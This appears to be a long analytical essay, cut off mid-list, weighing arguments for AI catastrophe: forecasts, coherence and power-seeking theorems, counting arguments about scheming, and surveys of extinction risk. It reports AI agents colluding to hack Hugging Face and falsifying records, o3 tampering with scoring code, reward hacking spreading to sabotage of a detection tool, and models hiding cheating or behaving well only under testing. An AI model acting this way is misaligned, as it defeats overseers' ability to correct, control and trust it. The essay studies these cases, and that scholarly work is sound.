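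Larger groups of forecasters have generally expected slower progress. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a short list of tests, including a Turing test and a video game. A general AI system must also assemble a model car. About 1,800 people had answered one question and about 1,900 the other.

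The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

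Such panels have also erred badly in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect the panel's forecasts for other benchmarks to be too slow, but a weaker reason to move its AGI date by any particular amount. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that proved hard to automate could delay the date for years after AI had taken over programming.

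## Whether mathematics shows that capable systems seek power

Even if we knew when superintelligence would arrive, we would not know what it would do. Defenders of the superintelligence argument expect it to seek power whatever its final goal, because power helps with nearly any goal. For almost twenty years, some of them have looked for mathematical support for this claim. They have argued that a capable agent must behave as if it were maximising a single quantity, and they have proved theorems about which actions are best under most possible goals.

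### Money pumps and utility functions

An agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent then has A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson uses such cases to argue that rational preferences must satisfy certain conditions.

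John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the usual conditions in the 1940s. They apply to lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of Z.
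- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when somebody could assign each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. AI safety researchers have combined this theorem with the money pump to make what they call coherence arguments. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to sure losses, and that a sufficiently capable agent would avoid them and so will act as if it were maximising expected utility. Defenders often add that such an agent would probably pursue a goal persistently, gather resources and resist shutdown.

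### Agents without a complete ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*, that no theorem proves the claim this argument relies on. Losses do not appear in Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They do appear in other theorems, but some of those constrain only an agent's beliefs about probabilities, and one assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

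Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still can't choose after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The person prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. They might swap A for B and later swap B for A−, losing a dollar for nothing. They can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up A, they refuse A−, and refusing it goes against none of their preferences because they don't prefer A− to B. Thornley shows that this rule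 protects an agent against every money pump of this kind, and that the agent never has to act against its preferences to follow it if it can foresee the trades and its strict preferences are transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't automatically apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

Some defenders reply that an agent following this rule would come to act as if it had complete preferences. After swapping A for B, it refuses A−, just as it would if it had always preferred B to A−. The more trades it remembers, the more of its choices fit a single ranking. But that ranking would depend on which trades happened to come first, so nobody could predict it from the agent's capability. Thornley has since proposed using gaps in preferences for safety. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would have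 no reason to give anything up for extra time. In 2024, he and his colleagues trained small agents in simple grid games to behave roughly this way. Researchers don't yet know whether a much more capable system would keep such gaps.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection in 2018. He argued that we learn nothing about an agent from knowing that it maximises some utility function, because any behaviour maximises one. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it performs and 0 to every other history of the world. Even the agent that paid three cents to go round in a circle maximises a function that ranks that trip highest.

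The usual answer is to consider only preferences about things such as money or finished tasks. An agent that wants money and pays to end up where it started is wasting it. This answer works, but it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the coherence argument was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. Shah did not conclude that AI would be harmless, since people might deliberately build goal-pursuing systems because such systems are useful.

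In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) says the strength of the pressure toward coherence is unknown. Grace describes a robot that runs on a vast number of if-then rules. It could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to get houses tidied, and nothing in its design would push it to become more consistent. Even an agent that tries to make its preferences consistent may fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it notices a conflict and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences still form a circle. Grace thinks buyers may prefer systems that pursue goals only moderately, because relentless ones are difficult to direct.

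Coherence alone doesn't imply that a system will seek power, because even a perfect utility maximiser might have a harmless goal. Defenders of the argument also need a claim about what most goals have in common.

### A fork with more options on one side

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known result of this kind. The final version, with Shah among the co-authors, appeared in 2021.

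A small example shows the main idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single outcome, where the agent must stay for good. The right path leads to a junction, from which it can go to any one of three outcomes and stay there. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, say a random number between 0 and 1. The four outcomes are equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so an agent that plays perfectly and cares only about the long run will go right three times in four. If the left path is shutdown and the right path means staying on, with n outcomes to choose from, shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 0.1% when n is 1,000.

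Turner and his co-authors define the power of a position s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward at s, and V*(s) is the most total reward an agent can collect from s onwards. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being at s, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, the left outcome has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

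The theorem doesn't require independent random draws. Suppose the left outcome is worth 10 and the three on the right are worth 3, 2 and 1, so the agent goes left. The four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 is on the right. Turner and colleagues proved that, whatever the rewards are, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of long-run outcomes as favour the smaller one, provided that the larger set contains a matching copy of the smaller. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to run straight into a ghost, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

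The proof covers agents that act optimally in environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that most real tasks don't fit this description and that even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Their count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although they point out that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and the theorem itself does not model people.

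### From keeping options open to catastrophe

Thorstad, who also doubts that AI would set off an intelligence explosion, thinks such theorems offer little support for a prediction of catastrophe. He raised five objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and developed several of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The later paper separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The superintelligence argument needs the third claim. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without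 destroying all their rivals if they give at least modest weight to the people in those rival countries.

Turner's definition of power adds to the problem. Under it, an agent that wants to save whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save whales, even if people lose nothing.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) comes closer to the claim that defenders need. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent moves resources to wherever they produce the most value by its own standards. An agent that does not care what happens in the region where people live will strip that region of anything it can use elsewhere. But this conclusion assumes that the agent is indifferent to people, which a critic would dispute.

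Thorstad's most interesting objection concerns how options are counted. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so engineers would have an easy way to retire a dangerous agent. A defender could answer that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, because counting one sheep is much like counting another. But the agent may also value the outcomes that survival keeps open about equally. In the fork example, if the agent valued the three outcomes on the right identically, it would go right only half the time. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how strong the tendency is without first deciding which outcomes differ in ways the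 agent cares about.

Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models have no moral understanding, whereas language models reproduce many human moral judgements. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model would understand what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about how a system would act in the middle of a long task, when nobody had asked for its moral opinion.

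### What random desires would produce

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and asks what it would then probably do. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and choose actions that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to survive, gather resources or improve itself. For example, if the agent's only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery.

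The tendencies Gallow finds can also be weak. Suppose an agent can choose a sure outcome or either of two gambles, each a coin toss between two further outcomes. If its desires for the five outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the sure outcome is best about 37% of the time, only slightly more than a third. The sure outcome has this advantage because each gamble averages two draws, and averages are less often extreme. He concludes that such tendencies at best weakly support the prediction that superintelligence leads to catastrophe.

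Critics of Gallow's approach say that a real agent's desires for different outcomes would not be independent, since an agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably like one with 1,001. They also say he should compare whole plans. Suppose an agent can either improve its technology first, which makes nine projects possible, or start on the one project already available. Each of the ten plans is equally likely to be best, but nine of them begin with better technology. Gallow could accept this example, because it shows the tendency towards more choices. He and his critics then disagree partly about how often technology, money or survival opens up more possibilities than it closes, which depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its desires.

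In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that agents tend to preserve their desires. They argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals, because once it has dropped a goal, it is not failing to pursue anything it wants. That may be right as an account of rationality, but an agent deciding today whether to accept a change will presumably judge the change by what it wants today, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. It could therefore resist the change even if accepting it would not be irrational.

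### Turner's caution and later defences

Turner has become cautious about his result. He softened an early version of it in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* because one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological". In 2022 he argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that rewards strengthen certain habits during training, and that a trained system need not pursue reward. If so, a theorem about perfect reward maximisers may not apply to any system that training produces. He has since said that he sometimes thinks about retracting the 2021 paper, because people may draw conclusions about trained agents from optimal ones.

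Later work has tried to close that gap. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to agents that fall slightly short of perfect play. In the fork example, the junction's power exceeds that of the left outcome by 1/4, so an agent whose average shortfall is less than 1/4 would still do better from the junction. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then showed that the results don't require perfect play, only a decision procedure that people could redirect towards different targets by changing its settings. An online exchange with Elstner raised a remaining limitation. This result describes a collection of possible agents and does not show that a particular one will seek power.

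In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They showed that if training picks one of those goals at random, the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result takes some account of what the designers did, but nobody has established that real training picks at random among goals that fit the rewards equally well.

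In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may often be of little use for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. It becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to do almost anything is valuable for almost any goal. The mathematics therefore gives defenders the most support in the situation they fear most, but it does not show how an agent would reach that situation.

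### The July 2026 incident

None of these theorems describes a language model, so it matters how real agents behave. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page account of the attack and outside investigators released a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, had spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and the safety group Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

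Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were taking a test of cyber skills, and an estimated 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and began to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. The report's LessWrong page mentions one agent that refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

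Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the podcast host Mounk that the test was badly designed and executed, and that talk of agents breaking out diverts attention from OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI had switched off safety controls to see what the models could do. Kaplan considers that reasonable in itself and compares it to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He also describes the swarm as a single program running many copies of itself, with no independent goals.

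Kaplan is right that the test was badly secured, and the impossible tasks pushed the agents strongly towards cheating. But it is little reassurance that most of the agents were copies, because copies can still divide up work and achieve things that none could alone. He also doesn't explain why so many agents continued after recognising that the attack was wrong. That finding weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding, because these agents apparently had that understanding and acted against it. The incident was also not entirely isolated, since OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

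Risk researchers see early instrumental behaviour in the incident. The agents sought information, access and allies, and some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, all of which would help them get a passing score. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

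The behaviour only partly fits the simplest theory. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, and a few ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. An agent that wanted only its own reward would normally avoid that. The agents may have cared about the group's success, or training may have taught them to cooperate, as one researcher suggested to the investigators. The aim was also narrow. The attack slowed when it produced nothing useful about the scorer and many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

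OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication, though the investigators said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had to rely heavily on one of the models involved to analyse the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Better experiments could distinguish between the two readings. If the agents behaved well whenever their tasks were solvable, the flawed test would explain most of what happened. If they still targeted outside systems, the tendency would be more general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations and retrain them without certain data to see which parts of the training matter. Wijk and his co-authors could not do this because they had no access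 to the main model in the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

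## Whether most possible minds would be hostile

The power-seeking theorems treat every arrangement of rewards as equally likely, but developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random. Much depends on which goals training produces. Many defenders of the superintelligence argument expect dangerous ones, partly because dangerous goals seem to vastly outnumber safe ones. This is a counting argument, an inference that the mind we build will probably have a property because most possible minds have it. "Hostile" here includes minds that are merely indifferent to people.

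### From possible minds to trained ones

Yudkowsky has stressed the number of possible minds since 2008. The version in Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices. That gives at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. Humans, who share one basic brain plan, occupy a tiny part of this space. So what an AI would do may, for most questions, depend on its design. Taken literally, this argument counts against confident predictions, including the prediction that AI will be hostile.

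Yudkowsky makes stronger claims elsewhere. The critic SE Gyges quotes a 2013 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we see as worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

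*If Anyone Builds It* is about trained systems, though, and its online supplement makes a narrower argument. In the supplement's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI was much smarter or in a new environment.

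As premises, the argument runs:

1. A very large number of goals would make a capable system perform well in training.
2. Only a tiny share of those goals would leave people safe if a superintelligence pursued them.
3. So most of the goals that training could produce are dangerous.
4. So training will probably produce a dangerous goal.

The argument moves from "most" to "probably" between 3 and 4. That move requires the further premise that training doesn't favour the safe goals strongly enough to make up for their rarity.

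Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, treats that step more carefully. He uses the word "schemers" for AI systems that perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it has worked out that scoring well now will help it get them later. In that sense, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well.

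Carlsmith doesn't think this makes a schemer the likely result. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the ratio is weak evidence of where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but car factories still produce cars. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, the argument that training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admits this version is "not especially principled". He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and has gone through ordinary training on long real-world tasks.

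### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. Suppose a network has learned to give each picture one of ten labels and gets every training picture right. There are 10^100 ways to label 100 new pictures, all compatible with its perfect training record, but only one is entirely correct, and fewer than one in 10^23 gets even half the pictures right. If whatever is true of most of these labellings were probably true of the network's own, the network would almost certainly have overfitted, meaning that it had memorised its training pictures and learned nothing useful about new ones. In practice, trained networks usually label new pictures well.

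The essay's example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems perfectly, and almost all are useless for any other sum, yet the network also learned to solve problems it had not seen. Networks can also learn the bad functions, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by deliberately training some that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks' parameter settings were close to those of good networks, but ordinary training did not lead to them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

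Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule can give different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. A post from May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if we choose two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. Sorting possible AI systems by their goals is likewise only one way of dividing them up.

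The parallel with overfitting works against any argument that relies on counting alone, but it doesn't show that training instils the goals developers want. Developers can detect an overfitted network because it gives wrong answers on new pictures. A schemer would do well on new tests too, because doing well is part of its plan.

Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the chance that future systems start scheming unprompted at perhaps 0.1%. So low a figure needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers, not just a refutation of an argument for scheming, and they briefly offer some. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it could now succeed. They also think a trained network is more likely to be a bundle of habits than a planner that stores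 its goal separately. These reasons justify lowering Carlsmith's estimate, but hardly by a factor of 250.

### Weighing goals instead of counting them

Defenders such as Evan Hubinger reply that a sensible count gives more weight to goals that training is more likely to produce. If dangerous goals outnumber safe ones by a million to one, but training is ten million times as likely to produce a typical safe goal as a typical dangerous one, the odds are ten to one in favour of a safe goal. If training is only a thousand times as likely to produce the safe goal, the odds are a thousand to one against it.

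Many researchers think that training favours simple patterns, partly because more parameter settings produce them. For example, if programs are 20 bits long, a rule that takes up 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs follow it, while a rule that takes up 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 do. Counting programs favours the simpler rule 1,024 to one, although each rule would count once if we counted rules. A defender can therefore accept that networks generalise well and still use a counting argument, by counting programs instead of rules.

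Applied to schemers, the calculation has a surprising result. Suppose a system's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. A schemer needs s bits for the scheming and g bits for whatever it wants. There are 2^g possible goals of that length, so all these schemers together have a weight of

2^g × 2^(−(s+g)) = 2^(−s).

If describing the intended goal takes h bits, a system with that goal has weight 2^(−h). If schemers have a combined weight of 2^(−s), the odds of a schemer are 2^(h−s) to one, however many goals a schemer might have. If h is 40 and s is 30, schemers are about a thousand times as likely as systems with the intended goal. If the two values are swapped, schemers are about a thousand times less likely.

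On this simple model, the dispute is about whether the intended goal or the scheming takes more to describe. Carlsmith suspects that h is small, because a capable model already understands ideas such as honesty and training only has to connect them to its motives. By his rough estimate, storing the concept of honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. A schemer also needs extra reasoning to work out why good behaviour serves its long-term aim, keep checking whether it could now escape or take over, and avoid developers' traps. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of this reasoning outweighs the benefit of having so many simple goals to choose from. One defender replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that any AI powerful enough to worry about can already plan and deceive, so scheming would require little extra. Nobody has measured either quantity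 in a real network.

Another defender, commenting on the May 2026 post, argued that safe goals would be rare under almost any weighting not designed to favour them. The post's author answered that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs. Natural selection produces legs anyway, and nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that reliably produces "don't kill us". The defender's own illustrative numbers largely support this answer, because nearly all of the final figure comes from beliefs about training rather than from the count of possible minds. The defender gave a random superintelligent network an almost infinitesimal chance of being friendly, but raised that to about 20% if it has first learned from human text and to perhaps 50% after further training.

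### An argument against evolution and an argument from it

Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists calculate that, say, one in 10^77 proteins works, and conclude that chance could never have found one. But natural selection doesn't have to find a working protein in one step, because it keeps what works and modifies it. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so evolution could get one from the other in a modest number of steps, however many useless proteins there might be. AI developers also start from existing systems and from data that people produced, and they can study each new model before building the next. Gyges says that MIRI's near-certainty of doom has always depended on ignoring this. He adds that no amount of evidence could reassure somebody who relies on counting arguments, because any progress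 is tiny compared with a number like 2^1,000,000.

Defenders reply that they don't picture a random draw. Their main precedent is human evolution, which selected relentlessly for spreading genes but produced people with other priorities. If Anyone Builds It reports an informal online poll that asked people whether they would pay $1 for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. That is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 ordinary children, but nearly 49% of more than 1,500 respondents declined. Yudkowsky and Soares caution against taking the poll too seriously, since the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's followers.

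*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, argues that its thesis relies on this analogy instead of evidence and makes no prediction that data could disprove. Training also differs from evolution in a relevant way. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that evolution couldn't have made people want genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean early in its training, so later training can use those concepts. Understanding honesty doesn't make a model honest, but it makes honesty easier to train.

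Gyges is therefore partly right. One precedent can show that a selection process sometimes misses its target, but not that AI training will miss "no matter how it was trained". That stronger claim needs more support, and the most obvious source in Yudkowsky's writing is the vast number of possible goals. But Gyges's objection barely weakens the more modest claim that good performance in training leaves a system's goals uncertain, because that claim requires only a few plausible alternatives, like those in the barn example.

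### How close is close enough

Training might also miss the intended goal by a harmless amount. Grace points out that people's values differ and would probably still differ after long reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other person. She concludes that anyone forecasting doom has to say how far off an AI's values would be and how far is too far, and nobody knows either.

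Yudkowsky answers that value is fragile. He argued that if you left boredom out of an otherwise perfect list of human values, the best future by that list might repeat one wonderful moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks very wrong, yet networks that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Someone writing down human values by hand might well forget boredom, but developers no longer work that way. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers intended, because its real goal could be almost anything. Her reassurance therefore depends on such systems being unlikely.

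Carlsmith concedes more to Yudkowsky, accepting that pushing slightly wrong values to the extreme would produce a future worth almost nothing to us, and that current methods won't get an AI's values exactly right. But he wants developers to build AI that follows instructions and refuses chances to seize power, rather than AI they could trust to run the world unsupervised. Refusing doesn't require a perfect picture of human values, and the AI has to do it only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would, but many are still reliable enough to use. Carlsmith nonetheless calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals from AI that is smarter than people and has strange motives. If an AI had any long-term aims of its own, it might look for a route to power that its scruples didn't cover.

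### What training has produced so far

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that supports both sides. A program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than to collect the coin, so performing well had not determined which goal it learned, as the barn example suggests. But moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted those levels.

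Language models also miss the intended goal, sometimes in more worrying ways. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its score. When METR asked, o3 said that such behaviour did not match what the user wanted. Many agents in the Hugging Face attack similarly recognised that they were doing wrong. OpenAI researchers found the same year that penalising a model for writing down its intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating.

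An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, shows how learning one kind of misbehaviour can lead a model to others. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but not on some longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks was much simpler and worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, which no count of possible goals would have predicted.

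Developers have had some success in correcting deception as well. In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported training models to reason, before acting, about an explicit rule against deceiving people. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may not be real, because the trained models also became better at recognising tests, and the researchers found that models behave better when they think somebody is testing them.

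Carlsmith observes that when current models deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly do it for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had gone rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal of its own. He also criticises pessimists who treat each failure as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat the much more common good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. His criticism is fair for ordinary misalignment, but good behaviour is weaker evidence against scheming, because a model that was competently hiding its goals would also behave well.

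The strict counting argument fails. Training strongly favours some of the goals that would earn high scores over others, and the faults researchers have found look like by-products of particular rewards, not samples from the space of all possible minds. Carlsmith's hazy version still holds, because good behaviour in training is compatible with several motives, some of them dangerous, and current tests cannot reliably tell them apart. That is enough for the moderate version of the superintelligence argument, which needs only a real chance that developers fail to instil the right goals. MIRI's figure of more than 90% requires evidence that training would keep failing to instil them even after developers had seen and corrected its earlier mistakes, and the number of possible minds is not evidence of that.

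## What a probability of extinction can mean

MIRI's figure of more than 90% is one of many published values of p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These values range from almost 0% to almost 100%. They often refer to different events, and nobody can calculate them the way an insurer calculates the risk of a car crash.

### The spread of estimates

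Yudkowsky and Soares have both given probabilities of extinction above 95%, assuming somebody builds superintelligence with roughly present methods. Alexander has given about 20%. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. The BBC later asked him about Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, which the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton called 10% not unreasonable but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

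Several groups have put the question to larger panels. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, and its *FAQ* describes the 2023 questions. The Czech site Smartmania reported the results of a December 2024 survey, published only in September 2026, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity. The institute's newest figures, from May and June 2026, are in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

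| Panel | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 | By 2100, AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

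These rows are hard to compare. The last one covers disasters that most people would survive, and its survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The rows also cover different periods. A 10% risk in every decade from now to 2100 would add up to more than 50%, so Hubinger's figure may be far more pessimistic than a researcher's 10% for the whole century.

The 2024 survey also had a mean of 18%, well above its median, because a minority gave very high answers. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. Nobody knows what the others would have said, but if their average had been 1%, the mean for everyone contacted would be under 3%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 questions. AI Impacts answers that it assigned three wordings at random and got similar medians. That is a good reply about wording,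 but it doesn't address the low response rate.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Most people who state a p(doom) show no calculation. Carlsmith did, in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from six steps, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. People become able to build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation: 65%.
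2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy it: 80%.
3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
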